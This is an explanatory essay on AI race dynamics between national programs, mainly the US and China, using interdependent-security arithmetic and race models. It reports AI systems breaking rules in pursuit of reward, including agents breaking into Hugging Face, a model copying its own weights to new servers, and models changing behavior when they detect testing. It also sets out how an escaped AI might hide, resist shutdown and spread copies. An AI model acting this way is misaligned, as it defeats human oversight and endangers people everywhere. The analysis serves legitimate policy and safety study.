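# Does a safer national AI program help if a rival's AI is just as dangerous?

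## The argument and what its terms mean

In September 2026, as American politicians argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control, two Texans in Congress drew opposite conclusions from that danger. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, compared the race to build the most advanced AI to driving toward a cliff, with the winner going over the edge, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

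Their disagreement is about what a country should do when others are also building dangerous AI. Spending money and time on making its own AI safer may give a country little protection if a rival is building AI that is just as dangerous, and if an AI that escaped control would do harm far beyond the country that built it. People mostly raise the problem about the United States and China, which have the two leading national programs. A national program is all of a country's advanced AI development, whether companies or the state run it. People who raise the problem worry most about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet and which would be far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

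The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that escapes human control harms people everywhere, whoever built it.
2. The rival's AI is as likely to escape as ours.
3. So making only our own AI safer leaves us exposed to the rival's.

"Ours" can mean either side's. A Chinese official who distrusts American safety practices can use the same three lines without changing a word.

Premise 2 compares the rival's AI with ours before the extra safety work, since afterward the two would no longer be equally dangerous. The premise matters less than it seems to, because if the rival's AI were half as likely to escape, we would still be exposed to it, only less so. The step to line 3 depends on an unstated assumption that our own AI, once safe, could not shield us from the rival's. If it could, making ours safe would also reduce the danger from the rival's.

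No policy follows from line 3, because it is only a statement about exposure. Getting from there to advice takes a further premise about what would work, and people supply four different ones:

- Stop everyone. The added premise is that nobody knows how to keep such an AI under control, and that states could agree to hold off and could check on each other. Casar's call for a treaty with China belongs here.
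- Get there first. This assumes that the front-runner can keep its own AI under control and then use it to fend off the rival's, or to prevent the rival from finishing.
- Make the rival safe. This assumes that the rival would use good safety methods if it had them, and that handing them over would not speed up its program much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, which gives even adversaries a reason to share.
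- Stop the rival. This assumes that sabotage, a cut-off of computer chips or an attack on data centers would succeed, at a cost smaller than the danger itself. Both countries in question have nuclear weapons.

A person can also accept all three lines and continue with domestic safety work alone, reasoning that one danger is better than two.

### Loss of control and controlled AI

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. This is possible because developers train an advanced AI rather than writing out its behavior line by line. Training rewards whatever scores well on some measure, which only approximates what the developers want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes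 an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

This is harmless in a simple game. The concern is a system that can make long plans, because staying switched on and controlling more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. Such a system would have reason to hide what it was doing and to keep people from shutting it down, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm as a by-product, for example from an AI that uses up resources people need.

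Bengio and colleagues list three things that would have to come together: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They report that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. In February 2026, they judged that current systems could not operate alone for long enough to bring any of this about.

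Events since then have cast some doubt on that judgment but have not overturned it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of reward, already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered about a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. Because the developers could still step in, the incident was not a loss of control as defined above.

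Other definitions are wider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where an AI actively undermines it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a scale that runs from deviation through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The narrow, active kind is the one that matters for the argument about national programs, because a country that slowly hands its decisions over to machines has a serious problem that its neighbors do not obviously share.

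An AI that escapes is different, because very little of what it would need is tied to one place. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do now, or persuade people to keep it running, as Rendall and colleagues point out. It might even send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, examines what stopping it would take. An AI operating at global scale depends on data centers, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so containing it means cutting it off from these. A government can do that on its own territory, but if copies are running abroad, it needs the other state's cooperation or has to violate that state's sovereignty. Dormant copies may also survive on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures end.

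In a minor cross-border case, an agent from OpenAI, an American company, has already attacked an Australian government portal, according to *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

Premise 1 is about AI much more capable than the systems that Bengio and colleagues assessed. They found that models could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, although in one laboratory study a model copied what it identified as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Gruetzemacher expects that automatic shutoffs and isolation would be enough to contain the mildest incidents. "Harms people everywhere" is therefore true of an escaped AI only if it is capable enough to spread and resist removal. A weaker one might wreck a company's network without spreading further.

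The danger of losing control of an AI is separate from what a government might do with an AI that obeys it. A controlled AI is an advanced AI that does what its developer or government wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, distinguishes the two dangers in an interview in The Contrarian, *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*. She worries about terrorists or hostile states using AI to make cyber weapons or new pathogens, and also about humans losing control of AI agents. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had only hostile use in mind when he warned that if China won the race it would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Better control does nothing against that threat and may make it worse, since a weapon is more useful when it reliably follows orders.

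Cruz's remark could be about either danger. GovTech reported that he had made it before, after Elon Musk told him that the chance of machines taking over within ten years was perhaps 10 or 20 percent, which suggests he was thinking of AI that nobody commands. It is hard to see why the nationality of such robots would matter, but his preference makes sense if American AI is more likely to stay under control or could defend Americans against Chinese AI. In the radio interview published as WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans and "impossible for us to control." On that definition, a controlled superintelligence cannot exist, so no country can win by building one.

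### "Does not help" and "equally dangerous"

Someone who says that making our own AI safer does not help may mean that it does not lower the danger at all. This is hard to defend. If either program could cause a catastrophe, removing one of them as a source lowers the total risk, unless the rival's AI is certain to escape regardless or would escape in exactly the cases in which ours would have.

A more modest version of the argument is that the reduction in risk is too small. Whether it is too small depends on the alternative. A reduction that is small compared with what a working treaty would achieve could still be very valuable if the treaty will never happen.

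In Congress, the usual complaint is that safety work takes time and so shortens the lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capabilities. Senator Ted Cruz, citing most technology leaders, put the American lead at about six months and said that China would catch up in that time if the government shut the industry down, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. Representative Brian Mast argued that even six days with a better model would let its owner find and plug holes before a rival had the same tool, in remarks carried by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky called it "extremely naive" to limit American development and expect China to follow, MeriTalk reported.

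People who object on these grounds can accept that safety work reduces the danger, but they have to show that the lead it uses up matters more than that reduction. This is harder to show than Cruz's example suggests, because his example is a complete shutdown, which delays development about as much as any safety measure could. Restricting what an AI system has permission to do would cause far less delay. Casar argues that even a pause would lose less of the lead than it seems. He says Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China as well. If he is right, a six-month pause would shorten the American lead by less than six months.

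"Equally dangerous" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the two programs' systems are equally likely to escape, or that they would do equal harm if they escaped. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on conflicts other than those between great powers, separates the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions) from the harm to expect if they do. A program can be worse on one measure and better on the other. If a careless program is a year behind a careful one at the frontier, its AI may be more likely to escape but too weak to spread far, while the careful program's AI may hardly ever escape but be unstoppable when it does. Judging which program is more dangerous requires multiplying the likelihood of escape by the harm for each.

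A single assumption can raise both the likelihood of escape and the harm it would do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, an escaped system would have that power itself and would be about as destructive as it could be. The paper argues that escape would also be more likely, partly because an AI this powerful suggests very fast progress around the level of superintelligence, which leaves less time to work out how to control it. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is overall. In the three-line argument, premise 2 covers only likelihood, and premise 1 covers the harm. Showing that the programs are equally dangerous in both likelihood and harm requires showing that both would produce AI capable of spreading, and would do so at roughly the same time.

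### Three senses of "shared risk"

People on all sides of this debate call AI a shared risk, but they can mean at least three things, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

Shared exposure means one failure anywhere harms everyone, which is the same claim as premise 1. Casar appealed to it when he said "we all still breathe the same air," in a speech that Common Dreams covered in *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The line echoes John F. Kennedy's 1963 speech on peace with the Soviet Union.

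Common cause means that programs fail for the same reason because they use the same methods. If American and Chinese developers both train AI by rewarding a stand-in for what they want, both may end up with systems that optimize for the stand-in instead. This can happen without shared exposure, just as two countries that build bridges to the same faulty design will each lose only their own bridges. Two AI programs with nothing technical in common would still have shared exposure if either one's AI could spread, because it would endanger everyone. A common cause supports premise 2 because it is a reason to expect similar odds of failure in both countries.

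Mutual threat means that each side's controlled AI endangers the other side. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could locate and destroy a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, leaving the country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures. If it could, the danger would come from an AI working as its owners intended, and the governments would share the risk only in that each threatened the other.

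Writers often group different kinds of risk together. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) describe two AI superpowers facing "shared risks without shared rules" and ask for ways to prevent accidents, cyberattacks and failures of autonomous systems. A cyberattack is something one country does to another. An accident may stay where it began or reach everyone, and a failure of autonomous systems could strike both countries separately because both built their systems the same way.

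## The arithmetic of one safe program and one dangerous one

Suppose we and a rival country are each building a superintelligence, and each program has a 20 percent chance of losing control of it. Extra safety work would cut our chance to 5 percent. The rival does no such work, and a loss of control by either program would be a catastrophe for both countries. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they can show which assumptions change the answer and by how much.

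### If the programs fail independently

Failures are independent if one program's failure makes the other's neither more nor less likely. In that case, if our chance of losing control is a and the rival's is b, the chance that neither program fails is (1 − a)(1 − b), and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Without the extra work, a and b are both 20 percent, so the total danger is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. The extra work lowers a to 5 percent, which reduces the total danger to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 percent.

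The work lowers our own chance of failure by 15 percentage points but the total chance by only 12. The other 3 points are cases where the work stops our AI from escaping but the rival's escapes anyway. In general, the gain is our improvement multiplied by (1 − b), the chance that the rival keeps control. If the rival had a 50 percent chance of failing, the gain would be 7.5 points, and at 90 percent it would be 1.5. The gain reaches zero only when the rival is certain to fail. Under Premise 2, the rival's AI is only as dangerous as ours, which is well short of certain failure.

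Economists have studied the same structure in airline security. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb was in a bag from Malta that nobody inspected when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) asked whether an airline has reason to pay for screening its own bags when it also accepts unscreened bags from another airline.

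In their model, an airline that does not screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that explodes on one of its own planes. A bomb from an unscreened partner reaches it with chance q. An explosion costs L. Screening costs c and removes all danger from the airline's own bags, but none from transferred ones. If the partner does not screen, the airline can expect to lose:

- c + qL if it screens
- pL + (1 − p)qL if it does not

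The factor (1 − p) is there because a plane can be destroyed only once. Screening is cheaper when c + qL is the smaller amount, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and L is 1,000. An airline with no partner would pay up to 200 for screening, and one with a partner that does not screen would pay up to 180.

The AI example fits this formula, with our 15-point improvement in place of p and the rival's 20 percent in place of q. The safety work is worth doing if it costs less than 0.15 × 0.8 × L, or 12 percent of what a catastrophe would cost us, which matches the 12 points we found before.

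The discount for a dangerous rival comes entirely from the assumption that two failures do no more damage than one. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) applies this assumption to events that cannot happen twice, or are so dreadful that nobody need consider a second. If damages added up instead, preventing our own failure would be worth the full 15 points whatever the rival did. The discount is therefore right for human extinction but too large for a lesser disaster, such as an escaped AI that wrecks a country's banks, because a second such disaster would add to the damage.

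Heal and Kunreuther also consider two airlines that differ from each other. The value of security to each airline then depends on the chance that a bomb reaches it from the other. If only half of the rival's AI escapes would do serious harm in our country, the 20 percent risk from the rival falls to 10 percent, and our safety work is worth 13.5 percentage points.

More rivals can make the discount much bigger. They do not in the airline case, because a bomb explodes only once. With ten airlines instead of two, the most that each would pay to screen when none of the others does is 180.9, almost the same as before. But a computer virus can damage every machine on a network, and Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of protecting one computer falls toward zero as the number of unprotected ones grows. An escaped AI that can copy itself is more like the virus. With two careless rivals, each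 posing a 20 percent risk, our safety work lowers the total danger by 9.6 percentage points. With five rivals the reduction is 4.9 points, and with ten it is only 1.6. The claim that one country's caution achieves little is therefore much stronger when there are many programs than when there are two.

One side's caution also makes the other's more worthwhile. If the rival cut its own danger to 5 percent too, our safety work would be worth 14.25 points instead of 12. A country that needed a gain of 13 points to justify the work would do it only if it expected the rival to do the same. Kunreuther and Heal find two stable outcomes in cases like this, one in which everybody invests in protection and one in which nobody does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better to skip the work even if the other did it.

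### If they fail together

Independence is a doubtful assumption if both programs train their AI in the same way. At the opposite extreme, both outcomes depend entirely on how hard a superintelligence is to control, which is unknown. Each program can cope with problems up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. At first, both fail in the hardest 20 percent of possible cases. After the extra work, ours fails only in the hardest 5 percent, but the rival's still fails in the hardest 20 percent. The total danger is the larger of the two chances, so in this case it stays at 20 percent and making our own AI safer does not help at all.

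The extra work is wasted only if it takes our program below the rival's level of danger and the two programs' failures coincide completely. If our program had started at 30 percent, reducing that to 20 would have lowered the overall danger by 10 percentage points, and only the work after that would have been wasted. If there is an even chance that the programs' failures coincide completely and an even chance that they are independent, the extra work lowers the overall danger from 28 to 22 percent. The true figure depends on how much the two programs' methods have in common.

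Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) named this situation and its opposite in a study of public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough for all of them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both rules with a city's defenses. The safety of a city with one wall of uneven height depends on the wall's lowest point, while the safety of a city with several walls depends only on the highest wall.

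In the example where the programs fail together, ours is 95 percent safe and the rival's is 80 percent safe, so both countries are 80 percent safe. If the programs fail independently, the rule for combining their safety falls between the weakest-link rule and the ordinary sum. Cutting our 5 percent risk by one point would then lower the total danger by 0.8 points, while cutting the rival's 20 percent risk by one point would lower it by 0.95. Hirshleifer (1985), a short correction to the earlier paper, mentions such intermediate rules, in which smaller contributions count for more.

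Hirshleifer concluded that a weakest link makes everyone more careful, because nobody can leave the work to others. Anyone who holds back lowers the total for everyone, including themselves. Under best shot, each can hope that somebody else will do the work. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supported the prediction that free riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot.

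In Varian's model, each party matches the other's effort up to the level it would want for itself, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. A government in this position has no reason to be more careful than its rival, though it has good reason to want the rival to take more care.

### If a controlled AI can defend against another

So far, a controlled AI has protected people only by not escaping. Suppose instead that one AI arrives before the other and, if it is under control, has a chance d of stopping the later one from doing harm. Assume again that failures are independent.

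If ours comes first, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. Our AI may escape, which has chance a. Or ours may stay under control while the rival's escapes and the defense fails, which has chance (1 − a) × b × (1 − d). If the rival's comes first, a and b change places. The total danger is then:

| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work, either order | 36% | 28% | 20% |
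| Extra safety work, ours first | 24% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Extra safety work, rival's first | 24% | 22% | 20% |

If our AI comes first, our safety work removes 12 points of danger with no defense (d = 0) and 15 with a perfect one (d = 1), so a better defense makes the work more valuable. If the rival's AI comes first, the same work removes 12 points with no defense and none with a perfect one because, assuming its owners wanted to protect us, a controlled rival AI would have shielded us from our own mistakes anyway.

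Even a perfect defense (d = 1) is not quite a best shot, because a catastrophe still follows whenever the first AI escapes, however safe the second is. In a true best shot, one controlled AI would be enough even if the other had already escaped, and the danger would be a × b, or 4 percent without the extra work and 1 percent with it. But the controlled AI would have to find and remove a hostile system that had a head start, which is harder than preventing one from escaping.

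Defense also changes the result for programs that fail together. If failures coincide completely and our program is first, the danger with the extra work is 20 percent with no defense, 12.5 percent with d = 0.5 and 5 percent with perfect defense. Without the extra work, it is 20 percent in all three cases. The benefit of the work therefore depends heavily on d, and people disagree about whether d would be close to 0 or 1.

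### What slowing down costs

The higher d is, the more it matters who is first, and safety work may make a program fall behind. Suppose d is 1 and our program is ahead. The rival has a 10 percent chance of being first if we race and skip the extra safety work, and a 50 percent chance if we slow down to do it.

Slowing down reduces the danger, even though the country loses so much of its lead. If it races, the danger is 20 percent, because the first AI has a 20 percent chance of escaping whoever builds it. If it slows down, it has an even chance of being first, with a 5 percent danger, and an even chance of coming second to a rival, with a 20 percent danger. The average is 12.5 percent.

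Being overtaken adds no accident risk compared with racing, because the rival's AI is only as dangerous as ours would have been if we had raced. Even if slowing down made the rival certain to be first, the risk would be 20 percent, the same as from racing. Racing can reduce the risk of an accident only if the rival's program is more dangerous than ours would be without the extra work. With these numbers, the rival's risk would have to be above about 39 percent, almost twice ours, before slowing down increased the danger. Otherwise the case for racing has to rest on something else, usually what the rival would do with an AI that obeyed it.

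Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds something similar in a race where each side decides when to deploy its AI. A catastrophe causes a loss of D, and the chance of avoiding one is π. The side that deploys first and the side that comes second then face the same expected loss, (1 − π)D. When a side compares the two positions, the loss cancels out and only the prize for being first is left. If a side thinks its own AI is safer, the comparison also includes D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of avoiding a catastrophe, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The worse such a side thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry.

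Tan sees the cancellation as bad news because it means that even an enormous shared danger does not hold anyone back. In Tan's comparison, a side that holds back comes second. The example above is more hopeful because waiting may leave us in front with a safer AI.

The example can also include the value of winning. If our own controlled success is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the rival's controlled success is worth W, we can compare racing with slowing down. If we race, we are first with a controlled AI 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and the rival is first with one 8 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8), so racing is worth 0.72 + 0.08W. If we slow down, our chance of a controlled success falls to 47.5 percent (0.5 × 0.95) and the rival's rises to 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8), so slowing down is worth 0.475 + 0.4W.

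Racing and slowing down are equally good when W, the value of a rival's controlled superintelligence, is about 0.77 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and our own controlled superintelligence is 1. Slowing down is better for someone who puts W above that. People who dislike the rival intensely may still give W a high value if they think extinction would be far worse than living under the rival's dominance. Someone who thinks dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction will put W near 0 and want to race.

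The break-even value depends heavily on how much of the lead the safety work uses up:

| Rival's chance of being first if we slow down | Slowing down is better if W exceeds |
|---|---|
| up to 24% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1 |

If the rival's chance rises from 10 to no more than 24 percent, slowing down is better even for someone who thinks the rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe, because the safety work improves our own chance of a controlled success. Safety measures that raise the rival's chance only slightly are therefore worth taking whatever one thinks of the rival. The last row of the table is Tan's case, in which waiting means coming second and only someone indifferent between the two winners would wait.

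### "Racing to the precipice"

The example treats the rival's level of safety as fixed, but each side may cut corners because it expects the other to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far this would go, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety counts, which amounts to setting d = 1, because a controlled first AI ends the danger regardless of what the losers build afterward.

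Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth W = 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so the break-even W of 0.77 in the example corresponds to an enmity of 0.23. The disaster value reflects the shared exposure of premise 1 because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, setting it at 0 for every team means that a disaster hurts them all equally.

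In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers taking slightly less care.

1. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the first AI works with probability s and its own success is then worth e more than a rival's.
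3. Against this, each unit of safety it gives up adds a unit of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain, s × e/μ, equals the loss, 1/n. That gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1. Teams are less careful when they dislike each other more, when there are more of them, and when skill matters less compared with taking risks.

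Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that capability can count for up to twice as much as cutting corners, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
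| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk, and so does adding teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, a team cuts corners when it knows it is weak, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more developers, more of it goes to speed.

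Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone knows, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The winner's safety is then its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent at an enmity of 1 and 40 percent at an enmity of 0.5.

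But Armstrong and colleagues also find that full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing for a dangerous military technology and conclude that learning about rivals has two opposing effects on risk. One is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart.

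*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a single winner, but lets each of two states only race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if the other races.

Their formulas can be converted to the scale used here. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. If the other state pauses, pausing is the better choice when W is above about 0.61. If the other state races, W has to be above about 0.90. Between those values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

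### What these models leave out

These races end with the first AI, which is the most important omission for the argument about national programs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the loser might still build its own, which would change both the danger and the best strategy. In the worked example, a weaker defense strengthens the case for caution, because coming first is worth less if the second AI can still cause a catastrophe. Slowing down is better once W exceeds about 0.69 with d = 0.5, or about 0.62 with d = 0.

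The example also assumes that slowing down does not change how dangerous the rival is. Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to doubt that, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, gives another. In that model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind deploys a risky technology only if it catches up. Slowing down could let it catch up and so cause it to deploy. Slowing down could also make a rival more dangerous if the rival relaxed its own standards on seeing a chance to win. In the example, if the rival's danger stayed at 20 percent when we raced, it would have to rise to about 35 percent when we slowed down to cancel the whole benefit.

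Real programs also adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the danger of getting ahead of that research is low, both firms racing is a stable outcome, and firms that start level cannot keep up a joint slowdown forever. Faster safety research does not remove the incentive to race, even when it moves almost as fast as AI development can. A model in which each side chooses only once cannot show this, because neither side can respond to what the other did.

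People may not follow these calculations either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that position in the race and the opponent's behavior affected how much risk participants took. The result is tentative because it came from exploratory analysis. The risks in the experiment also fell only on whoever took them, whereas an AI that escapes would also put others at risk.

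Finally, these models treat a country as a single decision-maker with one value for W. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may give short-term advantage more weight than the country's long-term interest would justify. Companies also have their own reasons to be first, so a government that decided slowing down was worth it would still have to get its developers to do so.

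## The view that it does not matter who builds it

In the worked example, each program had a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think the chance is close to 100 percent, whoever builds it. They argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the companion site If Anyone Builds It, they answer readers who want the "good guys" to build it first.

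### Why the builder would make no difference

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Present training methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend.
2. Engineers usually solve problems like this by trial and error, but with a superintelligence there is no room for error.
3. Today's engineers do not understand these systems well enough to get it right without trial and error.
4. So anyone who builds a superintelligence will almost certainly lose control of it, however good their intentions.

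Line 1 rests on the problem from the coin experiment, in which an agent that did well in training had learned the wrong goal. As Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same behavior, so developers largely do not know why a system does what they reward. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences "aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest." An American developer might reward a system for respecting elections, and a Chinese developer might reward one for obeying the Communist Party. Both systems could behave perfectly in training, but neither developer would know what its system would do once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

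This is also why they think a careful program would be hardly any safer than a careless one. They compare AI with the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl. Scientists understood that reactor well, and its operators neglected safety manuals that a more careful crew could have followed. AI developers have no such manual, so being careful gives them little to follow. They can run more tests, but Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior in response. A developer who tests more than a rival may therefore only collect more unreliable evidence.

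Suppose a careless program has a 99 percent chance of losing control of its AI and a careful one has a 95 percent chance. If only one country were building AI, care would raise the chance of a good outcome from 1 percent to 5 percent. But if a careless rival is also building it, and the two programs fail independently, the chance that at least one AI escapes falls only from 99.99 percent to 99.95 percent when we take care. With numbers like these, making our own AI safer does almost nothing to help.

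With the same numbers, the danger is still 99 percent if we build nothing and the rival carries on. On this view, a country that abstains achieves almost as little as one that builds carefully, unless its abstaining leads others to stop.

The weak point is line 2. Companies hope to do their trial and error on systems that are not yet superintelligent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two versions of this hope. One is that better AI gives safety researchers better systems to study. The other is that AI will do some of the safety research, which was OpenAI's plan in 2023 and is part of Google DeepMind's approach. This can work only if lessons from weaker systems still apply to much stronger ones, and nobody can check that in advance.

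Few people who take the danger seriously are as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares. Rendall and colleagues say that none of the catastrophic scenarios is inevitable. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human existence or that it is no threat. In a survey the same year, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Many researchers are worried, then, but they are far from agreeing that disaster is almost certain.

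### "The Manhattan Trap"

A weaker form of the view is that a builder might keep control, but the chance of disaster is still too high for racing to be in anyone's interest. Katzke and Futerman argue for this in *The Manhattan Trap*, without estimating how likely loss of control is. The title refers to calls for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such a project to Congress in 2024.

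Katzke and Futerman begin with what a supporter of such a project has to believe. One belief is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Without that, coming second would be tolerable. The other is that governments know this and care most about their own survival, since otherwise they would not be racing. From these two beliefs they derive three dangers:

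- **War.** To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival who understood this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that the fighting would stay limited.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat every army would be more destructive if it escaped and, because it would probably come from very fast progress, harder to control. Racing also moves people and money away from control research.
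- **Concentrated power at home.** Even a controlled superintelligence would let the few people in charge of it dominate their own country. A coup would be much easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. A racing government would also have to develop the AI quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say.

A country has to get past all three dangers to win. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting past each one, it would have only a 51 percent chance of getting past them all.

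Katzke and Futerman think that each of three ways a front-runner might hope to avoid war fails. The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the front-runner has nobody to race against. The front-runner might keep its project secret, but data centers and their electricity use are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the front-runner has no lead to spare for safety.

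Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

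The argument works only against people who hold the two starting beliefs. A politician can want American companies to stay six months ahead for commercial reasons without believing that superintelligence would bring world domination. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and they distinguish keeping a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence, objecting only to the race.

They also dispute the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call the situation a trust dilemma, because each side would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

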